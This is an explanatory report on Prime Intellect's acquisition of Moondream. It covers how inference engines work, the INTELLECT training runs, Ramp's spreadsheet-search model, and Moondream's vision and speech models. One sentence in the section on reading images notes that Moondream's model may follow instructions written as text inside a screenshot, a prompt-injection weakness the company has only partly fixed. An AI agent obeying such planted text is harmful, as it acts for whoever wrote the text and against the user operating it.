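# Prime Intellect's acquisition of Moondream

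## What did Prime Intellect buy, and what is AI inference?

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and sells tools for training and running AI models. On 13 October 2026 it announced on X that it had acquired Moondream, a small Seattle startup whose compact open models answer questions about images and locate objects in them. Moondream also writes software that makes models run faster. Its founders, Jay Allen and Vik Korrapati, are both former technical leaders at Amazon Web Services. They will lead Prime Intellect's work on inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it.

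The technology news outlet The Information reported the acquisition the same day in Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips and related services. On 14 October, Moondream posted a notice on its blog, and the Seattle news site GeekWire published Bishop's (2026) *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*, which gave the founders' new roles.

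In its post, Prime Intellect said the deal brought it Moondream's open vision models and inference optimizations. Korrapati described the gain as faster inference and efficient multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Bishop put much less emphasis on vision, reporting that Prime Intellect bought the startup largely for its technology for making models run faster.

That is a little surprising, because Moondream is known for its vision models, which by its own count are downloaded more than five million times a month. But the founders' new jobs support Bishop's reading, and so do the company's recent blog posts, which were mostly about Photon, its inference engine. An inference engine is the software that runs a model on a chip and schedules the requests. Moondream published seven posts between the release of its vision model Moondream 3.1 in July and the sale in October.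 Five announced new versions or abilities of Photon, one explained why live video strains inference engines, and one introduced two speech-to-text models.

In their short notices, the companies did not disclose the price, whether Prime Intellect paid in cash or its own shares, how many of Moondream's staff will join along with the founders, or what conditions the sale carried. Without a price, it is hard to tell whether Prime Intellect paid for a product or mainly hired a team. The $1 billion figure in the press coverage is the value that investors put on Prime Intellect itself in July, in a funding round that Axios' *pro rata premium first look* (2026) listed, and does not indicate what Moondream cost. The closing date is also uncertain. On 14 October, Moondream described the purchase as complete, while Bishop wrote on the same day that Prime Intellect "is buying" the startup, though that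 may only be a journalist's use of the present tense.

### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples or tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference uses the model to respond to requests without changing the weights. Inference continues after a training run ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and each request adds to its cost.

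Prime Intellect sells both. According to Sacra's company profile *Prime Intellect*, the company's training service, Lab, bills by the hour of chip time, while the standard version of Prime Inference, its service for running open models, bills by the token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a few characters long. The billing method matters for a deal like this one because a company that charges by the token earns more when software gets more tokens out of the same chip, unless competition forces it to cut its price, whereas a customer renting by the hour pays the same regardless of output.

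Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training that Lab offers, the model attempts a task many times and the software rewards the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, so a faster inference engine can make some training cheaper too.

The chip in question is nearly always a GPU, or graphics processing unit. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits the long multiplications that make up most of a model's work. A GPU does not organise that work itself. An ordinary processor, the CPU, sends it one program after another. Engineers call such a program a kernel, and a kernel usually carries out one step of the model's computation, such as multiplying the input by one block of weights. A large model has dozens of layers with several steps in each, so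 a single pass through it can take hundreds of kernels. (Photon's main technique is to merge many of them into one large program, a megakernel.)

### One request, from prompt to last token

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, to fix a bug. The agent's prompt has to include its history, such as the files it has opened and the commands it has run. One turn adds about 6,000 tokens to a prompt of 140,000, according to *Prime Intellect открыла слой инференса для чужих моделей* (ByteMaster, 2026), a Russian-language account of Prime Inference. Suppose the new tokens are the output of a failed test, and the model's reply will be 500 tokens, enough for a short edit to one file.

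The engine turns the text into tokens and places the request in a queue. When the request's turn comes, the GPU processes the prompt in a first phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process thousands of them in parallel. At each layer of a standard model, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one, then draws information from those tokens' values. The engine stores the keys and values in a part of the GPU's memory called the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the reply, and the user sees nothing until then.

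The remaining 499 tokens come from the second phase, decode. The GPU can no longer process tokens in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. Instead, the engine runs a loop in which the GPU runs the model once, the CPU picks a token from the result and records it, and the GPU runs the model again with that token as input. Moondream's *Popping the GPU Bubble* (2026), a post by the company's engineers, points out that the CPU does a surprising amount of work in each step, including choosing which requests to run next and preparing their data for the GPU. Computing one token is a small job for a GPU, while the CPU's work takes a fixed amount of time, so in a badly organised loop the GPU sits idle for part of every step. The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-reply marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

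The KV cache is what makes this affordable. Without it, the engine would have to process the entire text again for every new token. With a prompt of *p* tokens and a reply of *m* tokens, that comes to

*p* + (*p* + 1) + … + (*p* + *m* − 1) = *mp* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2

tokens in all. For the agent's turn, *p* is 146,000 and *m* is 500, and the sum is about 73 million. With the cache, the GPU processes each token once, which makes about 146,500. And if the engine has kept the cache from the agent's previous turn, the first 140,000 tokens are already there, so only the 6,000 new ones and the reply remain. (The new tokens still have to draw on the old keys and values, so the work does not shrink by quite as much as the count of tokens.)

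The two phases have different bottlenecks. In prefill, each weight that the GPU fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so the limit is usually how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode for a single user, the GPU has to fetch the weights again for every token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA's B200, a GPU for data centres, can read roughly 8 terabytes a second from its memory. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 27 gigabytes. Each pass through the model has to read all of them, which takes at least 3.4 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most about 300 tokens a second if each pass yields one token.

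This difference also causes problems when both phases run on the same GPU. If a GPU producing tokens for several users has to stop and process someone else's very long prompt, all of their replies stall. Prime Intellect avoids this by separating prefill from decode, as ByteMaster describes.

### One user's speed and the GPU's total output

The example so far has one user. A real service handles many requests at once, and the number in progress is its concurrency. During decode, the engine can group requests into a batch and run one pass for all of them, using each weight the GPU fetches for every request in the batch. Fetching the weights takes about as long as before, but each pass produces more tokens.

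Moondream's own measurements show the effect. In a 29 September post on Photon 2.6, reproduced in Releasebot's *Moondream Release Notes*, the company described running Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on one B200 GPU with up to eight requests at once. The test was light, with three short subjects (an explanation, some code and some mathematics) and replies of at most 256 tokens. Moondream priced the GPU at $6.25 an hour and calculated a cost of $2.10 per million output tokens with two requests running. The other costs below are based on the same hourly price and Moondream's other results.

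| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request | GPU rental per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 411 | $4.22 |
| 2 | 825 | 412 | $2.10 |
| 4 | 1,259 | 315 | $1.38 |
| 8 | 2,206 | 276 | $0.79 |

The speed for a single request is above the ceiling of 300 because Photon used speculative decoding here, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so a pass can yield more than one token. Going from one request to two doesn't slow users down, because the GPU had spare capacity. Adding more requests after that does. With eight requests at once, the GPU produces more than five times as many tokens as with one, but each user gets them about a third more slowly.

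A seller of inference has to pick a point on that scale. Someone reading a chatbot's reply will hardly notice the difference between 276 and 411 tokens a second, because both are far faster than anyone reads. Speed matters more for an agent, which has to finish each step before starting the next. If it takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each, the writing alone takes about 42 minutes at 20 tokens a second, and about two minutes at 400. With a faster engine, the seller can give each user more speed at the same cost, or handle more requests at once at the old speed and spend less on each token.

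The costs in the table are optimistic because they are based on a GPU that is busy for the whole hour. A service with few customers at night also pays for the idle time.

Memory limits how many requests a seller can add to a batch, because users share the weights but each needs a separate KV cache. ByteMaster puts the capacity of one decoder, the part of Prime Inference that handles decode, at 1.63 million tokens after compression. Just eleven agents with 146,000 tokens each would fill it, though it could hold hundreds of short chats.

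overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an NVIDIA test that shows what happens when a service takes on too many requests. NVIDIA ran GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on two of its DGX Station computers and gave it coding tasks. Total output peaked at 608 tokens a second with 16 requests at once, or 38 for each. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385, or 12 for each, and the average request took seven and a half minutes, so both the users and the owner of the machines were worse off. The most likely cause is a shortage of memory, since the model needs about 464 gigabytes before adding the caches of 32 coding sessions. If so, a smaller cache would have helped more than faster kernels, which would have made little difference.

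## What is Prime Intellect, and why does it sell inference?

Prime Intellect began as a marketplace for other people's GPUs. Its founders are Vincent Weisser, the chief executive, and Johannes Hagemann. In April 2024 they announced a $5.5 million seed round (a startup's first substantial investment). Distributed Global and CoinFund, firms known for investing in cryptocurrency, led the round.

Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, reported Weisser's reasoning that university researchers lacked computing power, while the big technology companies had plenty but kept their work private. Prime Intellect planned to gather spare GPUs from around the world on one platform, where customers could compare prices and rate each provider's speed and reliability. It opened this exchange in July 2024. It also planned to let people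 contribute computing power, code or money to train open models and share in owning them. Today the company mostly advertises models that a single business trains and owns.

The next round, led by Founders Fund in February 2025, raised $15 million. The investors included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Tri Dao of Together AI, which sells inference. Prime Intellect's announcement, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), already listed "dedicated inference" among the company's planned products.

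In July 2026 Prime Intellect raised a third, far larger round, a $130 million Series A led by Radical Ventures at a valuation of $1 billion. The investment arms of NVIDIA, Intel and Dell, which all sell AI hardware, also took part. According to Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, the company had more than 6,000 customers and had reached over $100 million in annualised revenue in under a year. Intel Capital's version of the announcement names Ramp, Zapier, Character.AI and NVIDIA among the customers, so NVIDIA invests in Prime Intellect, buys from it and makes its chips.

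The $100 million annualised revenue figure comes from the company, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the company may not have earned that much over a year. The figure works out at roughly $17,000 per customer, though a few large customers probably account for much of the total. The company did not break it down by product. If it includes the full price of GPUs that Prime Intellect rents out for other owners, much of the money goes to those owners. The figure also dates from about three months before Prime Inference opened, so it does not measure demand for that service.

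### The INTELLECT models

While it built the marketplace, Prime Intellect trained its own models, partly to show that its software worked. Training the first one tested whether scattered machines could do the work together.

In ordinary training, GPUs exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step, which requires the very fast connections inside a data centre. The internet links available to Prime Intellect were up to a thousand times slower. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a workaround based on an existing method called DiLoCo. Each eight-GPU machine trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The machines then averaged the changes to their weights and started the next 100 steps from the result. Exchanging data a hundredth as often, and using 8 bits for each number instead of 32, cut the traffic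 by a factor of 400.

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights. Thirty companies and individuals contributed computing power. Training on a trillion tokens of text took 42 days, with up to 14 machines on three continents working at once. With machines spread around the world, one exchange typically took just under eight minutes, so the GPUs spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when the machines were all in the United States. Training continued when machines joined or left one at a time, but when four out of twelve dropped out together, the team restarted from a saved copy.

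The resulting model was weak even for 2024. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from early 2023 that was also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1%. LLaMA-13B, which was slightly larger than Prime Intellect's model, scored 46.9%. The run showed that training over the internet was feasible, but not whether it could produce a competitive model.

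For the second model, the company moved to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better because a machine with a copy of the weights and some problems can generate attempts alone for a while. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which volunteers' machines generated the attempts and a cluster that the company trusted did the training. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and used 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming.

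When strangers can contribute, a volunteer could run a smaller, cheaper model and claim its answers came from the requested one. Prime Intellect's software therefore required each machine to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with every answer. A checker then repeated the calculations and compared the result with the fingerprint. Checking an answer could be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because checking finished text needs only prefill.

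The system worked, but INTELLECT-2 hardly improved on QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 76.6% for QwQ-32B, and 64.9% against 64.8% on the 2025 problems. On a test of following instructions, it scored about two points lower. Jaghouar and colleagues thought the main reason was that QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. They also tried to teach the model to reason for a set number of tokens, but did not succeed in the two weeks available.

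Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs for two months instead of on scattered machines. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from Z.ai. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 12 billion of 106 billion. They trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

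One likely reason for the change is the time it takes to send out new weights. In the INTELLECT-2 run, sending 62 gigabytes to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. INTELLECT-3's weights take up about 212 gigabytes at the same precision, so sending them at that rate would have taken about 48 minutes, while a full training step on the cluster took 25 minutes.

This time the gains were clear. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME problems and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Z.ai's finished version of the same base model scored 82.0% and 61.5%. GLM-4.6, a newer Z.ai model more than three times as large, still beat INTELLECT-3 on five of the six tests in the comparison. Prime Intellect ran most of these tests itself and published the code so others could repeat them.

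### How reinforcement learning uses inference

In the INTELLECT-2 run, generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues assigned 44 machines to inference and 16 to training because that split gave the best throughput. Most of the hardware in a reinforcement learning run therefore runs inference, as a chatbot service's hardware does.

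The way these models learn explains why. In both runs the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the software compared the score *S* of each attempt with the average for the group:

*A*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − mean(*S*₁, …, *S*₁₆)

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely in future and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model has nothing to learn from the group. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of this is

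*p*¹⁶ + (1 − *p*)¹⁶

If the model solves the problem one time in twenty, 44% of the groups are useless, and the figure rises to 85% if it solves the problem one time in a hundred. The software discards these groups and has the model attempt more problems, so harder tasks need more inference per training step. Jaghouar and colleagues expected the share of inference to keep growing for this reason.

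A faster inference engine could therefore save a lot of hardware. If it doubled the speed of the 44 inference machines, 22 could do the same work, and the whole run would need 38 machines instead of 60. Prime Intellect had already made large gains of this kind with INTELLECT-3. Attempts vary greatly in length, and a simple system leaves GPUs idle while it waits for the longest one. INTELLECT-3's software started a new attempt as soon as one finished, and installed new weights while the model was still generating answers. Without those mid-answer updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

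These runs used vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine. Senghaas and colleagues wrote that their software could work with other engines, which in principle leaves room for Moondream's Photon. They also found that the inference engine and the training software could assign noticeably different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights, and that this mismatch could crash a run after several days. They therefore ignored tokens for which the two probabilities differed too much. Anyone who brings a new engine into training would have to check that it doesn't make the mismatch worse, as well as checking its speed.

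On Lab, customers supply the tasks and the scoring, and Prime Intellect runs the training machines and the inference that produces the model's attempts at those tasks. According to Sacra, Lab had run more than 10,000 training jobs by its general release in May 2026.

### Training on a customer's own tasks: the Ramp case

Prime Intellect's main argument to customers is that a small model trained for one job can beat a large general one. Its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, describes a repeating cycle. A business runs a model and keeps a record, or trace, of each request. It turns the requests that went wrong into practice tasks with automatic scoring. It then trains the model on those tasks, compares the new version with the old one, and puts it into use, which produces the next set of traces.

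The best-documented example is Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software. Its spreadsheet editor, Ramp Sheets, includes an AI agent that answers questions about a workbook. Ramp Labs' *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* reports that, in the agent's traces, 17.8% of tool calls only opened tabs and read cells to find the data. After about three quarters of those calls, the agent had to read again, which suggests that it had often looked in the wrong place.

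Ramp handed the searching to a smaller model called Fast Ask. The model is based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. To train it, Ramp generated artificial workbooks with 14 types of question. The harder workbooks had irrelevant tabs and incomplete summary sheets. The model could list the sheets, read up to 1,000 cells at a time and run Python code, and it had 15 turns to answer.

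An exactly correct answer earned 1 point, with up to 0.1 extra for efficiency and 0.05 for brevity, so a wrong answer could never outscore a correct one by being quick. Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* describes one attempt. The task was to find the South region's revenue over three months. The model listed the sheets, found a monthly summary, read three small parts of it and added up the figures in Python. It made five tool calls and read 513 cells.

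Training took about 26 hours. The two companies then reported these results on questions that the model had not trained on:

| Model | Exact answers | Average time (Haiku 4.5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Ask | 66.25% | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.88% | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.38% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before training | 56.25% | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.88% | 1.00 |

Prime Intellect advertises Fast Ask as 27% faster and 4% more accurate than Opus, Anthropic's largest model in the comparison. The table supports both figures, if "4%" means percentage points. The funding announcement is easier to misread. It describes the model as "running 27% faster and far cheaper than Haiku", but Fast Ask was 5% slower than Haiku.

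Nobody outside the two companies has published a check of these numbers, and Will Brown, a Prime Intellect researcher, co-wrote Ramp's account. The lead over Opus is small. Ramp Labs mentions using 128 test questions for checks during training, and in a test of about that size, 4.4 points is roughly six questions, which could easily be luck. The test questions came from the same generator as the practice tasks, which favours the model trained on those tasks. According to Ramp Labs, much of the improvement came from learning to format answers as required, and the Claude models had no such training.

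Fast Ask is the same size as the model it started from, but it finished in 22% less time because it had learned to take fewer wasted steps. Training can therefore speed up inference without changing the inference engine.

Both companies say Fast Ask is much cheaper than the large models, but neither gives a price. The claim is plausible because the model uses so few weights per token.

The case also covers only part of the cycle. Ramp used its traces to find the problem, then trained on artificial workbooks. Neither company has described a second round based on Fast Ask's mistakes.

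Prime Intellect has since published two more cases, again with its own or its customers' figures. It reports that a search model from the company Mixedbread, also with 35 billion weights, beat Claude Fable 5 by nearly 10 points on a test of office documents at less than a third of the cost. The search model was used with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a large general model still did part of the work. In the other case, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL improved from 34.0% to 57.7% on a test of business workflows after about 11 hours of training on 128 GPUs.

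### From training models to serving them

Fast Ask's training took little more than a day. After that, a company that sells only training can't bill the customer again until they come back, while the company hosting the model keeps earning. The host also handles every request, so it can easily offer to collect the traces for the next round of training. Neither company has said who hosts Fast Ask.

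For a long time, Prime Intellect left much of the inference business to others. When it released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025, it offered access through its own website and API, but in its release post, *INTELLECT-3*, it thanked Parasail and Nebius as the model's inference providers. On 2 October 2026 the company opened Prime Inference, and it bought Moondream less than two weeks later. In November it launched Model Factory, where a customer can train a model and deploy it directly on Prime Inference, through the same interface used for GLM, DeepSeek and other open models. The company still resells some models that run on other providers' hardware.

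Thousands of customers can share one copy of a popular open model, which keeps its GPUs busy. Custom models are harder to serve efficiently because a model like Fast Ask has a single customer, who may have little use for it at night. One solution is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a shared base model. Many customers can then use the same GPUs, each with a different adapter. Prime Intellect supports this, according to the description of *Local Models*, a 2026 talk by Abdallah, Weisser and colleagues.

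Training a customer's model doesn't guarantee that Prime Intellect keeps the customer, though. It promises customers that they own their models, so they can take the weights to any host. This is easy to do with Prime Intellect's own models. FriendliAI, another inference company, offers a later version of INTELLECT-3, which runs on just two H200 GPUs according to its page *INTELLECT 3.1*. Serving a model on the platform where it was trained is convenient, but the customer has good reason to leave if another host is much cheaper or faster.

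Prime Intellect is also a heavy user of its own service. In August 2026 it released Prime Agent, a coding agent, and then had the agent rewrite its own software in the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 9 October 2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents worked on this over two weeks and used over 200 billion tokens from the company's GLM-5.3 service. The work must have begun before Prime Inference opened to the public. Usage averaged about 165,000 tokens a second, although most of these were probably repeated prompt text that the engine had already cached. At that volume, reducing the cost of each token saves Prime Intellect money even without new customers.

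## What did Moondream make, and what becomes of it?

Both of Moondream's founders worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Jay Allen, the chief executive, spent seven years there and helped build AWS IQ, a marketplace for hiring AWS specialists. He had also been chief technology officer of the home-services company Porch, a senior director at the games company Zynga, and a Microsoft employee for a decade. Vik Korrapati, Moondream's chief technology officer, spent nine years at AWS.

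Moondream drew attention with Moondream 2, which it released in March 2024. According to The Decoder's *Seattle startup shrinks computer vision AI to fit in your pocket*, the model could answer questions about a picture, read the text in it, and count or classify objects. Its appeal was its small size. GeekWire reported 1.6 billion weights, and Moondream's later documents list 1.9 or 2 billion, which is still small enough for a phone. The company kept releasing improved versions under the same name.

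In October 2024 Moondream announced a $4.5 million pre-seed round, which VentureBeat reported first. The investors were Felicis Ventures, Microsoft's M12 GitHub Fund and Ascend, a Seattle firm. Allen said customers in transport, retail, manufacturing and security were eager to add vision to their products. Prime Intellect had raised a similar amount, $5.5 million, six months earlier.

Two months later, on 4 December, Moondream announced that it had bought Pongo, a Seattle AI lab that had built a model for ranking search results and the cloud systems to run it for customers (Moondream, 2024). Pongo's founders joined Moondream to work on its models, cloud service and products. Moondream praised the founders at length in the announcement and did not mention any plans for Pongo's search product, so it seems to have bought Pongo mainly for its people.

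Moondream's size when Prime Intellect bought it is unclear. Johannes Hagemann, Prime Intellect's co-founder, has described Moondream as "literally a two man frontier lab". That can't have been true at the end of 2024, when the Pongo deal had given it Pongo's founders as well as its own two. The Pongo founders may have left since, or Hagemann may have meant that Allen and Korrapati did most of the research. Moondream announced four updates to Photon and two speech models in September 2026 alone, which is a lot of work for two people. If Hagemann meant "two man" literally, Prime Intellect got Moondream's entire staff when it hired the founders.

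### How the models read an image

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and outputs text or coordinates. Moondream's models have two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. According to the model card for version 3.1 (Moondream, 2026), the encoder is SigLIP2, an existing model that Moondream did not design.

The software first cuts a large picture into as many as 12 tiles. The encoder divides each tile into squares 14 pixels wide and computes a list of numbers that describes each square and its surroundings. The model then converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form as the numbers the language model uses for words. A picture cut into 12 tiles becomes about 2,300 image tokens. The language model processes the image tokens and the user's question together in a stage called prefill, then writes its answer in a stage called decode.

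A question like "How many vehicles are on the road?" may have a one-word answer, so the model does almost all the work before it produces the first output token. The coding agent's turn, by contrast, needed 500 passes through the model to write its reply. According to Moondream's model card, the image encoder uses the most compute when a program asks several questions about one picture, and the card recommends saving the encoder's output for reuse.

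The card lists five skills, each with a fixed form of input and output:

| Skill | What the user supplies with the image | What the model returns | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A question | A text answer | It gives no measure of confidence |
| Caption | A choice of three lengths | A description | Long captions invent details |
| Detect | The name of an object, such as "the red car" | Up to 200 boxes, each with a confidence score | It misses objects under about 12 pixels |
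| Point | The name of an object | The centre of each one, up to 64 | Words like "water" have no clear centre |
| Segment | The name of an object | The exact area of each one, up to 50 | It loses parts of thin things such as cables |

The model gives coordinates as fractions of the picture's width and height. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a box whose left edge is at 0.25 starts at pixel 480. A program can use these numbers directly, without interpreting a sentence, which makes the model convenient for cameras and robots. For video, the program must select frames and send them as separate pictures, because the model can't follow changes over time.

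Since the models can also find buttons on a screen, some customers use them in agents that operate a computer. The model card warns that the model may follow instructions that appear as text in a screenshot, and Moondream has only partly fixed this.

### Why Moondream 3 is cheap to run

Moondream 2 was a dense model, so it used all its weights for every token. A bigger dense model would probably have been more capable, but also slower and more expensive to run. To avoid this, Moondream made Moondream 3 Preview, introduced on 18 September 2025, a mixture of experts. It has 9 billion weights but uses only 2 billion of them for each token (Moondream, 2025).

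In most layers, the weights are in 64 groups called experts. A small routing step picks eight of the 64 for each token. The first four of the 24 layers are dense, according to the documentation of Voxel51, which makes software for working with image data. The published totals show roughly how the weights divide. If *e* billion are in experts and *s* billion are always in use, then

*s* + *e* = 9 and *s* + *e*/8 = 2,

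which gives *e* = 8 and *s* = 1. (The card for version 3.1 instead lists eight experts with two in use, plus one that every token shares. That can't be right, because a quarter of 9 billion is already more than 2 billion. Moondream labelled the card preliminary.)

The GPU does about as much arithmetic per token as it would for a dense model with 2 billion weights. It still has to hold all 9 billion in memory, which takes about 10 gigabytes according to the model card. Fetching weights takes most of the time in decode, so the saving there can be large. NVIDIA's B200 can read 2 gigabytes in a quarter of a millisecond, compared with 1.1 milliseconds for all 9.

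The saving in memory traffic shrinks when several requests share the GPU, because different tokens need different experts. Each token needs an eighth of the experts. If the routing were random, the chance that none of *n* tokens picked a particular expert would be (7/8)ⁿ, so eight tokens would together need about two thirds of the experts, and sixteen would need nearly 90%. The GPU would then fetch most of the weights on every pass, although each fetch would serve more tokens. The reduction in arithmetic remains, but the design helps most when a camera or robot sends one request at a time.

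To make the new model, Moondream copied the weights of Moondream 2 into the experts and trained it further. It also raised the amount of text the model could handle from about 2,000 tokens to 32,000. Reinforcement learning worked so well that the company used more computing power on it than on the initial training. The model learned to refer to particular points in the picture while it reasons, so a user can check what it was looking at.

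The preview was slow because Moondream had not yet optimised its inference code, and the company admitted that answers took much longer than it had expected. A mixture of experts saves computation only if the software takes advantage of it. Moondream's August 2026 post, *Photon 2.0*, says that Photon began as an engine for the company's own models. The second version extended it to Qwen and Gemma, open models from Alibaba and Google. Photon, reportedly the technology that Prime Intellect wanted most, therefore grew out of Moondream's vision models.

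### Moondream 3.1

Moondream released version 3.1, its latest vision model, on 7 July 2026. The model still has 9 billion weights and uses 2 billion at a time. In its launch post, Moondream compared it with four other models on 14 tests, and it came first on eight. The other models included Qwen3.5 9B, a general model of the same total size, and SAM 3, which specialises in finding and outlining objects.

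Most of the tests ask the model to draw boxes around objects. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the model's boxes that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the real objects that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Suppose a picture shows ten pallets and the model draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Then *P* is 75%, *R* is 60% and F1 is about 67%. The first five rows below show F1, and the rest show scores for written answers.

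| Test | Moondream 3.1 | Qwen3.5 9B | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday objects) | 81.5 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
| SKU-110K (crowded shop shelves) | 52.8 | 44.3 | 33.9 |
| DOTA-v2 (aerial pictures) | 59.6 | 50.4 | 26.1 |
| CrowdHuman (people in crowds) | 74.5 | 64.4 | 82.9 |
| HumanRef (people who fit a description) | 70.4 | 84.9 | 27.9 |
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 86.0 | 70.7 | n/a |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 88.6 | 92.9 | n/a |
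| GSM8K (school mathematics, text only) | 63.0 | 89.5 | n/a |

Moondream ran all these tests itself. The mathematics result comes from the model card and is not among the 14 tests in the launch post. It shows the trade-off the company made, since 3.1 is good at finding things in pictures but much weaker than Qwen at general reasoning.

Moondream's training method also affects how to read the scores. The company sells a fine-tuning service called Lens, which adapts a model to a customer's task. For 3.1, it treated each benchmark as one of those tasks. It trained a separate adapter on the images that each benchmark sets aside for training, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then merged what the adapters had learned into the main model by on-policy distillation, in which the main model writes its own answers and training moves its choices towards those the specialised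 version would have made. The merged model scores slightly below the separate adapters.

The test images were separate from the training images, and Moondream explained the procedure openly, so there is nothing improper about this. But a model trained for these particular tests will probably do less well on a customer's own pictures. Ramp's spreadsheet model had the same training advantage over its rivals. The results are better evidence that Lens works when a customer has good training examples. Some of the leads are also tiny. On PixMo-Count, a counting test, 3.1 beat Qwen by 0.02 points.

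Fine-tuning a small model like this is cheap. Moondream's *Computer Use* describes a fine-tuning run that taught the preview version to click on the right part of a screen. The run took 1,500 steps and about 12 hours, and cost $181. Lens and Prime Intellect's Lab both train adapters for customers, so the merged company now has two similar services.

When it launched 3.1, Moondream also announced a partnership with Cloudflare, which has data centres close to users in many countries. For a small model, sending data to and from a distant data centre can take longer than the computation. In Cloudflare's tests on a simple picture, the first token arrived in 20 to 30 milliseconds and a full detect request took about 160. Cloudflare offers every skill except segment, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. Moondream charges the same on its own cloud service, where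 it cut the output price from $2.50 when 3.1 came out.

### The move into speech

At the start of September 2026, Moondream added support for speech recognition to Photon. On 22 September it released two speech-to-text models of its own, Parakeet Redux and Parakeet Ultra. Both are modified versions of Parakeet, which NVIDIA's *Parakeet TDT 0.6B* describes as an open model with 600 million weights that covers 25 European languages.

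Redux is a compressed version for ordinary processors and Macs. According to the announcement, which Releasebot reproduces, Moondream cut the weights from 1.2 gigabytes to 178 megabytes. The original file uses 16 bits per weight. In the encoder, the part that analyses the sound, Moondream allowed only three values (−1, 0 and +1), which take log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per weight. The whole file averages about 2.4 bits per weight, presumably because the weights outside the encoder keep more precision and the packing isn't perfect. As with language models, fetching the weights from memory often limits the speed, so a smaller file also makes the model faster. On a MacBook Air's M2 processor, Redux transcribes 38 seconds of audio per second.

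Ultra keeps the full-size weights. Moondream trained it further to make it more accurate, and recommends it for noisy recordings when a GPU is available.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words actually spoken, so lower is better. Moondream reported these rates:

| Recordings | Redux | Original Parakeet | Ultra |
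|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English (average of seven tests) | 6.55% | 6.26% | 5.80% |
| Speech with background noise | 9.04% | 6.72% | 5.82% |
| Business recordings | 6.96% | 6.15% | 5.79% |
| Average across 25 languages | 10.56% | 11.62% | 9.55% |
| Long talks | 2.51% | 2.71% | 1.94% |

Compression makes Redux only slightly less accurate on clean English speech. With background noise, it makes about a third more errors than the original. This matters because Redux is meant for laptops, which people often use in noisy places. Redux beats the original across the 25 languages and on long talks. Compression alone would hardly improve a model, so Moondream probably gave Redux extra training.

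Two days later, Moondream also added speech generation to Photon, using Qwen3-TTS and Kokoro, two open models from other developers. By then, most of Moondream's announcements were about running other people's models.

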